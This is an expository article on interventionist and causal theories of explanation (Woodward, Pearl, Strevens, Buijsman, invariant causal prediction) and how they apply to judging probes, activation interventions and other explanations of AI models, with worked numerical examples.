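# Interventional accounts of explanation and their use in judging explanations of AI models

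## Explanations of AI models and the language of cause and effect

Under an interventional account of explanation, explaining an outcome means identifying what would have to change for the outcome to change. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known version of this account. In his version, an explanation is better when the relation it cites is more invariant, meaning that the relation continues to hold under a wider range of changes to the variables or the circumstances. Researchers now use the same idea to judge explanations of why an AI model produced a given output.

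Most of these models are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, combines them using fixed multipliers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers the network computes internally for a given input are called its activations. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones, so no programmer chose the individual weights or can say offhand what each one does.

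Explanations of such a network come in several kinds. A feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, such as the extra income that would have got a loan application approved. A circuit is a set of internal components that researchers claim carry out a particular task together. A high-level algorithm describes the computation in steps a person can follow, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third".

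### A probe for refusal

An experiment on refusals shows that two results about the same activations can differ greatly. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with about 1.7 billion weights. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused the other 147, nearly always with an opening like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei then trained a probe on the activations at the end of each question, before the model began its answer. The probe distinguished questions that led to refusals from those that led to wrong answers 89.4% of the time.

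The probe shows that the activations contain information about the coming refusal. It does not show whether the rest of the network uses that information, so it does not establish the reason for the refusals. Always guessing "wrong answer" scores 73.2%, because wrong answers are the larger group, and a classifier that sees only the words of the question scores 82.0%. The wording helps because all the refusals came on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. The activations add 7.4 percentage points over the wording alone, which is much larger than the noise.

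There is a similar doubt about probes for harmful requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), these probes clearly outperformed predictions from the prompt's words on a set designed to defeat keyword matching. But on an independent set, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

Kazei then changed the activations on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding a push along the probe's direction just before the first word of the answer. With a push about nine-tenths as large as the activations, 97% of the answers opened like refusals, compared with 10% with no push. Random pushes no larger than the activations had no such effect. However, only 30% of the pushed answers ended as refusals; in the others, the model wrote the hedged opening and then answered anyway. Forcing the opening words directly, without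 changing the activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. So the direction controls how the answer opens, but the experiment does not show why the model opens that way on some questions and not others.

### Structural causal models

Causal inference provides the vocabulary to state how the probe result and the push result differ in kind. Much of this vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the field as the study of the consequences of interventions, and adds that it needs assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations.

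Its basic object is the structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, each saying how that variable is produced from its direct causes. The formal definition in Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model
- variables V, whose values the model accounts for
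- one function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes in V and from some of the background variables
- a probability distribution over U

All the randomness comes from the background variables U. Once these have values, the functions determine everything else. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so it shows which variables depend on which, but not the form of the functions.

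An intervention is a change to one variable that affects others only through that variable. In the causal model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. The notation do(X = x) stands for this operation. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x, whereas P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x.

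These two quantities can differ greatly, as in the following example with invented numbers and three variables, each either 0 or 1. Z equals 1 with probability 0.5. X equals 1 with probability 0.8 if Z = 1 and 0.2 if Z = 0. Y equals 1 with probability 0.9 if Z = 1 and 0.1 if Z = 0. X has no effect on Y. In the refusal case, Z could represent whether a question concerns recent events, X whether some activation is high, and Y whether the model refuses.

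An observer who only watches will find a strong connection. Among the cases with X = 1, Z is 1 in 80% of them, and among the cases with X = 0, in 20%. Hence

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Now suppose someone sets X by hand. The equation that tied X to Z is gone, so Z is 1 in half the cases whatever value X has, and

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

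The observed difference is 48 percentage points, but the effect is exactly zero. Z is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even though neither causes the other.

The right number depends on the question, and naming the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question, makes the choice explicit. For predicting Y from an observation of X, the estimand is P(Y = 1 | X = x). For deciding whether to change X in order to change Y, it is the difference between P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). More observational data will make the estimate of 0.74 more precise but will not move it closer to 0.5.

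Knowledge of the causal graph can close the gap. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, works through the case where Z is the only common cause of X and Y and someone has recorded all three. The effect of setting X is then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The right-hand side contains no "do", so ordinary observations are enough to compute it. In the example, it averages 0.9 and 0.1 with equal weight, which gives 0.5. The answer depends entirely on the graph being right, and this assumption cannot be tested against the data because, as Pearl points out, this graph has no testable implications when X may also affect Y.

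If nobody has recorded Z, the observations of X and Y fit a second model just as well, in which X is a fair coin and Y copies it with probability 0.74. Setting X to 1 raises the probability of Y to 0.74 in the second model but not in the first. The effect of X on Y is therefore not identifiable, which means that more than one answer fits the available evidence and assumptions equally well.

### The causal ladder

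Pearl ranks questions on three rungs by the information needed to answer them. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this ranking to research on the internals of language models, using refusal as their running example.

| Rung | Quantity | Question about refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(Y given X = x) | Do certain activations go together with refusal? |
| Intervention | P(Y given do(X = x)) | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? |
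| Counterfactual | The value Y would have had under X = x, given what actually happened | The model complied with this harmful request. Would it have refused if the activations had been different? |

Evidence for a claim on a lower rung is not enough to establish a claim on a higher one. Kazei's probe belongs on the first rung and the push on the second. Joshi and colleagues note that a refusal probe can be accurate even if an earlier layer encodes some other concept (Z in the example) that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. For safety refusals, that concept could plausibly be harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found one direction in the activations for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. Pushing along the harmfulness direction could lead models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended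 to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. A probe trained on refused and accepted requests could therefore be detecting harmfulness, the refusal itself, or a mixture.

The step from the second rung to the third is easier to overlook. Suppose an experimenter sets X many times and finds that Y equals 1 half the time, whether X is 0 or 1. Y may equal the result of a hidden coin flip regardless of X, or it may equal that result when X = 0 and its opposite when X = 1. Both mechanisms predict the same results for every such experiment. But if X and Y were both 0 in a particular case, setting X to 1 would have left Y at 0 under the first mechanism and changed it to 1 under the second. X can therefore make a difference in every case even when its average effect is zero.

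Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one rung leave questions on the higher rungs undetermined. The wording of research papers does not always reflect this limit. In a pilot audit, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence.

### A trained network as a causal model

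The theorem is a problem for people who have data but not the mechanism behind them. A trained network puts its users in the opposite position. Write x for the input, a₀ for the numbers that enter the first layer, and aₗ for the activations at layer l. Then

a₀ = x, and aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁) for l = 1, …, L

where the last list, a_L, is the output. These are structural equations. Each layer's activations have the previous layer's as their direct cause, and the trained weights fix the functions fₗ. The input plays the part of the background variable. Once a researcher has settled on a distribution of inputs, say Kazei's 784 questions with equal weight, nothing in the definition of a structural causal model is missing. Overwriting the activations at one layer and running the remaining layers carries out do(aₗ = a) exactly.

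Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who has the mechanisms can read off causal answers or simulate them, but they consider this hopeless in many practical settings where causal inference is used. It is routine for networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) says that researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network with perfect precision, unlike in weather, brains and economies.

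Language models add a complication because the software that runs them usually picks each next token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities from the network. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, bring this step into the same framework. They add a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the network's score for each candidate token and pick the token with the highest total. This reproduces the network's probabilities exactly and moves all the randomness into background variables. With the random numbers held fixed, the prompt and the weights determine the text, so one can ask what the model would have written with the same random numbers after an edit to its internals. Other ways of drawing tokens yield the same probabilities but different answers to that question. The weights alone do not determine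 which answer is right, and Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice on grounds of precedent and simplicity.

Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, stays on the second rung of the ladder because it lacks the structural model that counterfactuals need. That seems too strict for a network that runs without randomness. The prompt and the weights then determine every activation, so no hidden factor remains to infer, and rerunning the same prompt with one activation replaced gives the counterfactual output for that prompt. Their warning has more force when the question is about a concept. To find out what the model would have done had it not represented a request as harmful, researchers must first establish which activations represent harmfulness and what values they would otherwise have taken.

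This is also why having the equations does not give a person a usable explanation. At each token, Qwen3-1.7B passes a list of 2,048 numbers through 28 layers, so a record of the layer outputs alone contains more than 57,000 numbers per token. The record is accurate and contains every cause of the refusal at that level of detail. Geiger and colleagues accept that in an obvious sense all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, but say that we lack an understanding of the principles behind its behavior. The Stanford AI Lab calls the situation "something of a paradox". A person can go through every operation in the code and still not know whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

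The lab illustrates the point with a tiny network that adds three numbers without error. Anyone can list its weights, but that leaves open whether the network first adds two of the numbers, stores the sum and then adds the third, or gets the same totals some other way. A proposed answer is a small structural causal model, with variables such as "sum of the first two numbers". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on network internals in these terms, with the network as the low-level causal model and the proposed algorithm as the high-level one. The hard part is showing that the two correspond. Unlike an epidemiologist, who usually starts with meaningful variables such as smoking and cancer and has to work out the mechanism, a researcher studying the inside of a network already has the mechanism and has to work out the meaningful variables.

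### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A network's equations describe the model, but its training data came from a different causal system, the world. An explanation can be true of one and false of the other. In the Z-X-Y example, suppose a developer trains a model to predict Y from X alone. If training succeeds, the model outputs 0.74 when X = 1 and 0.26 when X = 0, so changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.48. This intervention shows that the input has a real causal effect on the model's prediction. In the world that supplied the data, changing X still does not affect Y.

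If the developer also supplies Z as an input, the best possible predictor ignores X and outputs 0.9 or 0.1 depending on Z. X no longer influences the model, although nothing in the world has changed. How much an input influences a model's output therefore depends partly on which other inputs the developer included.

Some questions involve both the AI model and the part of the world it describes. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income and savings as inputs. Editing the income entry while leaving savings alone shows how the model responds to that entry. But if the applicant had really earned more for the past ten years, their savings would probably have grown too, and both inputs would have been different. Working out the model's decision in that case requires the network's equations and a causal model of household finances, and only the equations are available for inspection.

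Joshi and colleagues caution that even when a network has learned something about how its data arose, the process implicit in its activations may differ from the true one because of the network's architecture or training. Kazei makes a related distinction between refusal and correctness. The model itself produces a refusal, so some trace of it must exist in the late activations. Whether an answer is correct depends on how the answer relates to the world, and the model need not represent that relation. Measurements on Qwen3-1.7B fit this reasoning. A probe for correctness beat the best predictor built from features of the question by only 2.4 points, which is within the noise, and pushing along the probe's direction had no comparable effect on the answers. Llama 3.2 3B, however, gave margins of 21 to 25 points for correctness on two other sets of questions, so some models evidently do carry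 a signal about whether their answers are true.

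## Invariance under intervention as a test of explanation

In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers of science held that to explain an event is to derive it from a law of nature. Carl Hempel developed the most influential version of this view, the deductive-nomological model. Woodward's *Explanation* describes an explanation in this model as a sound deductive argument whose essential premises include a law and usually some facts about the particular case. Anyone who knew the premises beforehand could have expected the event.

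Some arguments pass this test and still explain nothing. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-meter flagpole casts a 10-meter shadow on level ground. The pole's height, the sun's angle and the laws of optics entail the shadow's length and explain it. The shadow's length, the angle and the same laws also entail the pole's height, but the shadow is not why the pole is 10 meters tall. Similarly, one can derive the storm from the barometer reading because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, but the reading doesn't explain the storm. The philosopher Wesley Salmon added a case of irrelevance. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr. Jones regularly takes them, so Mr. Jones will not get pregnant.

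Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that these arguments fail to show what would have happened if things had been different. Sawing 2 meters off the flagpole would shorten the shadow by 2 meters. Shining a lamp on the end of the shadow would shorten the shadow but not the pole. Mr. Jones would still not get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills.

The right direction of explanation depends on the system being explained. A flagpole's shadow does not explain the flagpole's height. But Buijsman (2022) points out in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (XAI means explainable AI) that if an algorithm calculates the height from the shadow and the sun's angle, the shadow does help to explain the algorithm's output.

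### Four conditions on an intervention

"If the barometer needle fell, there would be a storm" is ambiguous. If the needle fell because air pressure was falling, a storm would probably follow, but if someone forced it down, the weather would not change. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) calls a counterfactual "active" when an intervention makes its if-clause true, and he holds that only active counterfactuals matter for causal explanation. For the barometer, he imagines a random number generator that picks a high or low reading. Someone then moves the dial to that reading and drives a nail through it. The generator does not depend on the weather, and the nail disconnects the reading from the air pressure.

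Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) states four conditions for an intervention on X with respect to Y. In a drug trial, for example, X is whether a patient takes the drug, Y is whether the patient recovers, and the intervention variable I is the experimenter's assignment of patients to groups.

- I must cause X. The trial fails here if the patients in the treatment group throw their pills away.
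- I must act as a switch, so that at certain values of I, X depends on I alone. The trial fails here if patients in the control group can buy the drug elsewhere, because their own choices still help to determine who takes it.
- Every causal path from I to Y must pass through X. A placebo effect violates this condition: patients who learn that they are in the treatment group become more hopeful, and the hope itself helps them recover.
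- I must be statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X. The trial fails here if the healthier patients end up in the treatment group.

These conditions allow for the drug's own effects. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, its assignment will correlate with the bacterium's death, but that death lies on the path from the drug to recovery. An imprecise intervention violates the conditions because it also changes causes of the outcome that are not on the path from its target to the outcome.

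### Direct and total causes

Woodward uses interventions to define several kinds of cause. X is a total cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed.

A pair of equations from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* helps to show how these come apart:

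Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

U and V stand for outside influences. X affects Z directly, with strength b, and also through Y, with strength a × c. Raising X by one unit changes Z by b + ac if Y is free to respond, and by b if Y is held fixed. If a = 2, b = 6 and c = −3, the two effects cancel, so X is a direct cause of Z but not a total cause.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The rewritten system implies the same correlations among X, Y and Z as the original, so someone who only observes these variables cannot tell the two systems apart. But if the equations are read causally, an intervention that raises Y by one unit changes Z by c in the original system and does not change Z in the rewritten one.

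Woodward offers another way to distinguish such systems. If each coefficient represents a separate mechanism, we should be able to alter one without altering the rest. Suppose the original equations are correct and something disrupts the mechanism by which X affects Y, changing a. Only a changes in the original system, but d also has to change in the rewritten one, because a is part of it. Woodward compares a system with separable coefficients to a machine with independently changeable parts, and thinks that describing a system in this way is itself a kind of understanding.

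### Invariance over a range

An explanation of why Y has the value y needs a generalization that relates changes in X to changes in Y, and the statement that X has the value x. *Making Things Happen* sets minimal conditions for such an explanation. Both the generalization and the statement must be at least approximately true, and the generalization must give y when an intervention sets X to x. The generalization must also correctly give a different value of Y under at least one intervention that would set X to another value.

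Accidental truths fail this test. Woodward imagines that every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 is a dime. This generalization would still hold if Mars were in a different position or the air pressure in Paris changed, but it would fail if someone put a penny in the pocket, because the penny would not become a dime. Since almost any truth survives changes in unrelated conditions, Woodward requires an explanatory generalization to survive at least some interventions on the variables it mentions.

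A spring clears the bar easily. Hooke's law relates the force F that a spring exerts to its extension x:

F = −kx

Here k is the stiffness of the spring, and the minus sign means that the spring pulls back against the stretch. A spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per meter, stretched by 0.1 meters, pulls back with 5 newtons. The law also gives the force it would have exerted at other extensions, such as 2.5 newtons at 0.05 meters or 10 newtons at 0.2 meters. If the metal starts to deform permanently at 0.3 meters, the spring will not exert the 20 newtons that the law gives for 0.4 meters. The law is then invariant only under interventions that keep the extension below 0.3 meters. It still explains the 5 newtons, because 0.1 meters is well inside that range. On Woodward's view, it would do so even if nobody knew where the range ended or why.

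Woodward separates the invariance of a generalization from its scope, the number or variety of systems it applies to, so it would not matter if this were the only spring in the universe with that stiffness. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example that the microwave radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero throughout the universe. This generalization has enormous scope but no clear invariance, because it is unclear what intervention could test it, and slightly different conditions in the very early universe would have made it false.

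Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring how a car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal on a flat, dry road. The relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed, so it explains the speed, but only shallowly. A hill, a headwind or a cleaned spark plug would disrupt it, while the engineering principles behind the car would still hold. Nearly every change that would disrupt the principles would also disrupt the pedal relation, but not the reverse, so we can rank the principles as more invariant without measuring the range of changes each can withstand.

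For many pairs of generalizations, neither range of invariance contains the other. In those cases, Woodward says, the comparison depends on which changes matter in a given field. The Phillips curve, for example, describes a historical trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Robert Lucas argued that the trade-off would disappear once a government tried to exploit it, because employers and workers would come to expect the inflation. Economists regard that as a serious failure, but they don't count it as a flaw that a nuclear war would also disrupt the trade-off. So calling a relation "robust" means little unless we say which changes it is supposed to withstand.

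### Explanatory depth

Hitchcock and Woodward use these differences to say when one explanation is deeper than another. In their view, a deeper explanation answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They list seven ways one generalization can be more invariant than another. For example, it can be more accurate within the same range, or have a wider range. Its range can also be better placed, such as by extending both above and below the actual value instead of only below.

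A generalization's range of invariance should not have gaps around the actual value. Hitchcock and Woodward add a term to Galileo's law of falling bodies that is zero only at a few chosen heights, so the resulting formula is wrong at every other height. They compare it to a broken watch, which gives the right time twice a day, and deny that it explains anything.

A generalization is also better if it holds no matter how the variable got its value. Suppose a formula predicts a plant's height from the total water it receives over the growing season. The formula fails if someone gives the plant most of its water on the last day. A formula that used weekly amounts instead of the total would hold under more interventions.

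The remaining two items on the list concern background conditions. A generalization can be less sensitive to them, or it can include them as variables, which Hitchcock and Woodward consider perhaps the most fundamental improvement. Galileo's law for an object falling from a height of h meters is

h = 4.9t²

where t is the time in seconds. From Newton's laws, the corresponding formula for a short fall is

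h = ½ (GM/R²) t²

where G is the gravitational constant, and M and R are the mass and radius of the planet. Both formulas say that an object dropped from 19.6 meters on Earth lands after 2 seconds. Only Newton's can say what would happen on Mars, where the fall would take about 3.25 seconds. It shows what the number 4.9 itself depends on.

A law that combined Galileo's law with a law about gases would also be more general, in that it would cover more systems. But it would add nothing about what affects how long an object takes to fall, so Hitchcock and Woodward do not count it as deeper. They acknowledge that depth can conflict with accuracy. For example, a detailed theory of plant growth might predict a particular plant's height less well than a crude formula fitted to data on water and fertilizer.

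### Circularity and causes beyond human reach

Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes, so an obvious objection is that his account is circular. He accepts that it cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but denies that the circularity is vicious. To find out whether a drug cures a disease, an experimenter has to know how patients came to take it and whether the assignment correlates with their prior health, but not whether the drug works. In general, testing one causal claim means assuming that others are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is stronger against Pearl's definition, which requires an intervention to leave all other mechanisms intact, apparently including the one from X to Y whose existence may be in question.

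The definitions also have enough content to conflict with rival theories. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the failure is a cause of the death on Woodward's account, because watering the plant would have saved it. The failure is not a cause under theories that require a continuous physical process transferring something like energy or momentum.

Nancy Cartwright has complained that philosophers generally take for granted the important thesis that invariance under intervention is the mark of a correct causal claim. Woodward responds to the related worry that he confuses how we find causes with what causes are. He holds that "X causes Y" means that Y would change under an appropriate intervention on X. This is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks of causation as a physical process. But using interventions to judge explanations requires only the weaker claim that interventions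 are good evidence of causation, which both sides can accept.

Another objection is that nobody can manipulate some causes, such as the moon's gravity, which causes the tides, or the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. The very early universe had causes but no agents. Earlier philosophers who tied causation to human action struggled with such cases. Woodward's four conditions for an intervention do not mention people, so a natural process can be an intervention. He even allows interventions that are physically impossible.

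He does require a clear idea of the change. Nobody knows what it would mean to turn a particular raven into a trout, so there is no intervention on a variable whose values are "raven" and "trout". The idea of changing the moon's mass is clear, because Newton's theory predicts the tides for any lunar mass. The objection shows a limitation of the account but does not refute it. Where no one can carry out the intervention, we can be no more confident in the causal claim than in the theory that predicts the result.

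### Relevance and Strevens's account

Other critics accept that explanations should cite what makes a difference, but dispute how Woodward measures it. Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, proposes that the depth of an explanation depends on the range of circumstances it identifies as leaving the outcome unchanged. Suppose a ball breaks a window at 20 meters per second, and any speed above 8 would have done the same. The explanation "it was going faster than 8 meters per second" identifies a wide range of speeds that would also have broken the window. A full theory of how glass fractures answers many more questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as how the cracks would have spread at other speeds, but most of the answers have no bearing on why the window broke at all.

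Woodward's account allows information about irrelevance to be explanatory. His 1997 paper, for example, treats it as explanatory that the electric field of a long charged wire depends on the charge density and the distance, and not on whether the wire is copper or iron. But the critics have a point, because his measure of depth does not directly reward leaving out detail that the question does not need. The threshold is a better answer for someone who asks only why the window broke, and not why it broke in that pattern.

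In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens bases his account of explanation on removing irrelevant detail. He starts with true premises that entail the event in a way that follows how its causes produced it. He then removes each premise, or makes it less specific, as long as the premises still entail the event. What remains is what made a difference to the event. This procedure removes the ball's color and replaces its exact speed with "faster than 8 meters per second". To rule out premises like "either a fast ball or an earthquake struck the window", Strevens also requires the possibilities a premise allows to involve similar causal processes.

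Strevens's and Woodward's accounts treat backup causes differently. Suppose Ann's ball breaks the window, and Ben would have thrown his own if Ann had not. Preventing Ann's throw would not have saved the window, so a simple intervention on her throw does not show that the breakage depends on it. Strevens counts Ann's throw as essential because, without it, the premises about what actually happened no longer entail a broken window. In his 1997 paper, Woodward sets such cases aside by considering only general patterns, not single events. In his 2003 book, he holds fixed the fact that Ben did not throw, and then asks what would have happened without Ann's throw.

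Neither approach is clearly better. Strevens's procedure requires a detailed causal account to start from, which is rarely available for economies or diseases but is available for a trained neural network. Woodward's requires only the result of an intervention, but finding no change can be misleading when backup mechanisms exist.

### Mathematical explanations

Some explanations do not seem to involve causes. A mother cannot share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three, and no intervention will make it divisible. Hitchcock and Woodward discuss the claim that planets have stable orbits because of the number of dimensions of space-time. A derivation could show what would happen with five dimensions, but it is implausible to call that the result of an intervention. They suggest that every explanation answers questions about what would have been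 different, and that an explanation is causal when the answers describe the results of interventions.

In a later chapter, *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that machine learning models are mathematical rather than causal, because a model is an abstract function and only the chips that run it contain causes and effects. He finds that changes to a model's inputs, data or internal parts can satisfy all four of Woodward's conditions for an intervention if "causes" is replaced by a suitable kind of dependence.

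The direction of explanation is a difficulty because causes explain their effects and not the other way round, while mathematical relations can be read both ways. Some philosophers answer that changing the input fixes the output, whereas many different inputs could produce a given output. Marc Lange has objected that this asymmetry tends to disappear once the situation is described in enough detail. Buijsman finds support for Lange in tools that calculate the smallest change of input that would produce a desired output, since these return a single answer. He instead bases the direction on the order of execution, since a computer reads the input before it calculates the output, and overwriting the output at the end does not alter the input.

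For most purposes, this restores the causal vocabulary. Researchers change activations in a running program, where earlier steps cause later ones. The exceptions are facts that no change to the program could alter. Buijsman's example is a theorem about fairness. Suppose more women than men carry a disease, and a test estimates each person's risk. Except in special cases, the test's estimates cannot be accurate on average for both sexes while male and female carriers get the same average score and male and female non-carriers get the same average score. Adjusting the test can change which requirement fails, but one of them must fail for mathematical reasons.

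### Buijsman's standard for explanations of AI models

Buijsman's 2022 paper turns Woodward's definition into a requirement for explaining a model's outputs. Let b be the model, X₁ the actual input and G a proposed generalization. G explains the output only if it is accurate for X₁ and for at least one other input X₂ that leads to a different output:

G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε and G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε, where b(X₁) ≠ b(X₂)

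The tolerance ε is the largest error that the person seeking the explanation will accept. A single counterfactual, such as "with a higher income, you would have got the loan", does not meet this standard because it lacks a rule. A map of the most important pixels also falls short because it doesn't show how they matter. Buijsman still considers such maps useful for spotting problems.

He cites user studies to support the demand for a rule. In one, by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), people who saw two counterfactual examples for each decision were no better at identifying the deciding factor or predicting the system's behavior than people who saw no explanation. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but no better at prediction, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision. The evidence therefore favors rules over bare examples, but it does not show that rules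 help people understand a model in general.

Among the explanations that qualify, Buijsman prefers those with abstract variables, breadth and accuracy. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) showed that the preference for abstraction needs a limit. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "The card was red" is a better explanation than "the card was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red too. But suppose "something stimulating" means something red, food, a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to the brain. "The pigeon met something stimulating" then covers even more cases but is a worse explanation. Buijsman therefore adds that the variables should be specific, leaving out alternatives such as food and tickling that make no difference when a red card is present.

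In one example, Buijsman applies the standard to a photograph that Hendrycks and colleagues found of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel. An image classifier labeled it "banana", but got the picture right when the shovel was red or blue. The explanation "with a red shovel, the label would have been correct" is true but gives no rule. The function the classifier computes from the pixels is perfectly accurate, but its variables are individual color values, so it doesn't help a person much. Buijsman prefers "the image is mostly yellow", which is abstract and would apply to many other pictures.

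The three versions of the photograph show that the shovel's color affects the classifier's output in this scene, but they do not establish that rule for other images. A classifier that can recognize lemons and school buses presumably does not label them all bananas. Testing the rule would require changing the amount of yellow in many different scenes. This would probably lead to a narrower rule, for instance that yellow leads to "banana" when the main object has a certain shape or fills much of the frame.

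Buijsman counts an explanation as broader, and so better, if it also applies to other models. His main example is a classifier that recognizes a fish called the tench by the fingers holding it. He explains this by saying that fingers and tench often appeared together in the training photographs, so relying on fingers was the easiest way to improve accuracy. The same explanation fits a hiring system that learned to reject women. This looks like the kind of generality that Hitchcock and Woodward call irrelevant to depth, since the hiring system has no influence on how the classifier identifies fish.

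Buijsman replies that the broader explanation also covers how this classifier would have turned out with different training data. Changing the training data is an intervention, so breadth has a place within Woodward's account. The explanation is then deeper if it holds across the models that different training would have produced, regardless of how many unrelated systems it fits. A developer could test it by adding photographs of tench without hands to the training data, retraining the classifier, and checking whether it still relies on fingers.

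## Invariance across settings as a way of finding causes in data

On Woodward's account, a relation is explanatory if it would continue to hold under certain interventions. Often nobody can carry out those interventions, but there are data from several settings that differ in ways nobody controlled, such as different hospitals, countries or years. If an outcome Y depends on its causes in the same way in every setting, then a relation that changes between settings cannot be the whole mechanism that produces Y. Statisticians use this reasoning in procedures that pick out the causes of Y from a list of candidates. Researchers check explanations of AI models in a similar way when they find an explanation on one set of prompts and test it on another.

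### Haavelmo's autonomous equations

The idea has roots in economics. Trygve Haavelmo, whose gas pedal example Woodward borrowed, developed it in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) under the name "autonomy", a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. An equation is autonomous to the extent that it would still hold if other parts of the economy changed. Haavelmo made this precise by imagining all the structures an economy could conceivably have. An equation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of them.

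Combining two or more equations gives what Haavelmo called a confluent relation. It depends on all the equations that went into it, so it is never more autonomous than any of them, and usually less. Any system of equations yields infinitely many confluent relations, and Haavelmo thought that logic and mathematics alone could not distinguish them from the original equations. He called finding the autonomous relations an art that required factual knowledge of the economy.

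Haavelmo also distinguished a relation's autonomy, which is how well it would hold up under hypothetical changes, from its persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur. A fragile relation can last for decades if nothing disturbs it. Similarly, a factor can have a large potential influence on Y but no visible influence in a data set because it hardly varied during data collection.

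### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned autonomy into an algorithm. It takes measurements of a target Y and a list of candidate causes from two or more settings, which they call environments. The algorithm has three steps:

1. For every subset of the candidates, including the empty set, test whether Y relates to that subset in the same way in all environments.
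2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Return the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

In the linear version, "in the same way" means that a regression of Y on the subset has the same coefficients and the same error distribution in every environment. A fast version of the test fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

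Here is an example in which X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + N₁

X₂ = Y + N₂

N₁ and N₂ are independent noise terms with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance of X₁ is 1 in setting A and 4 in setting B, and nothing else differs. The variance of Y is therefore 2 in A and 5 in B. With enough data, the four possible subsets give these results:

| Predictors of Y | Setting A | Setting B | Result |
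|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2 | Error variance 5 | Fails |
| X₁ | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Passes |
| X₂ | Slope 0.67, error variance 0.67 | Slope 0.83, error variance 0.83 | Fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Passes |

The slope on X₂ is Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + 1). This is a confluent relation in Haavelmo's sense, because it depends on the variance of X₁ as well as on the equations for Y and X₂. Changing the variance of X₁ therefore changes the slope.

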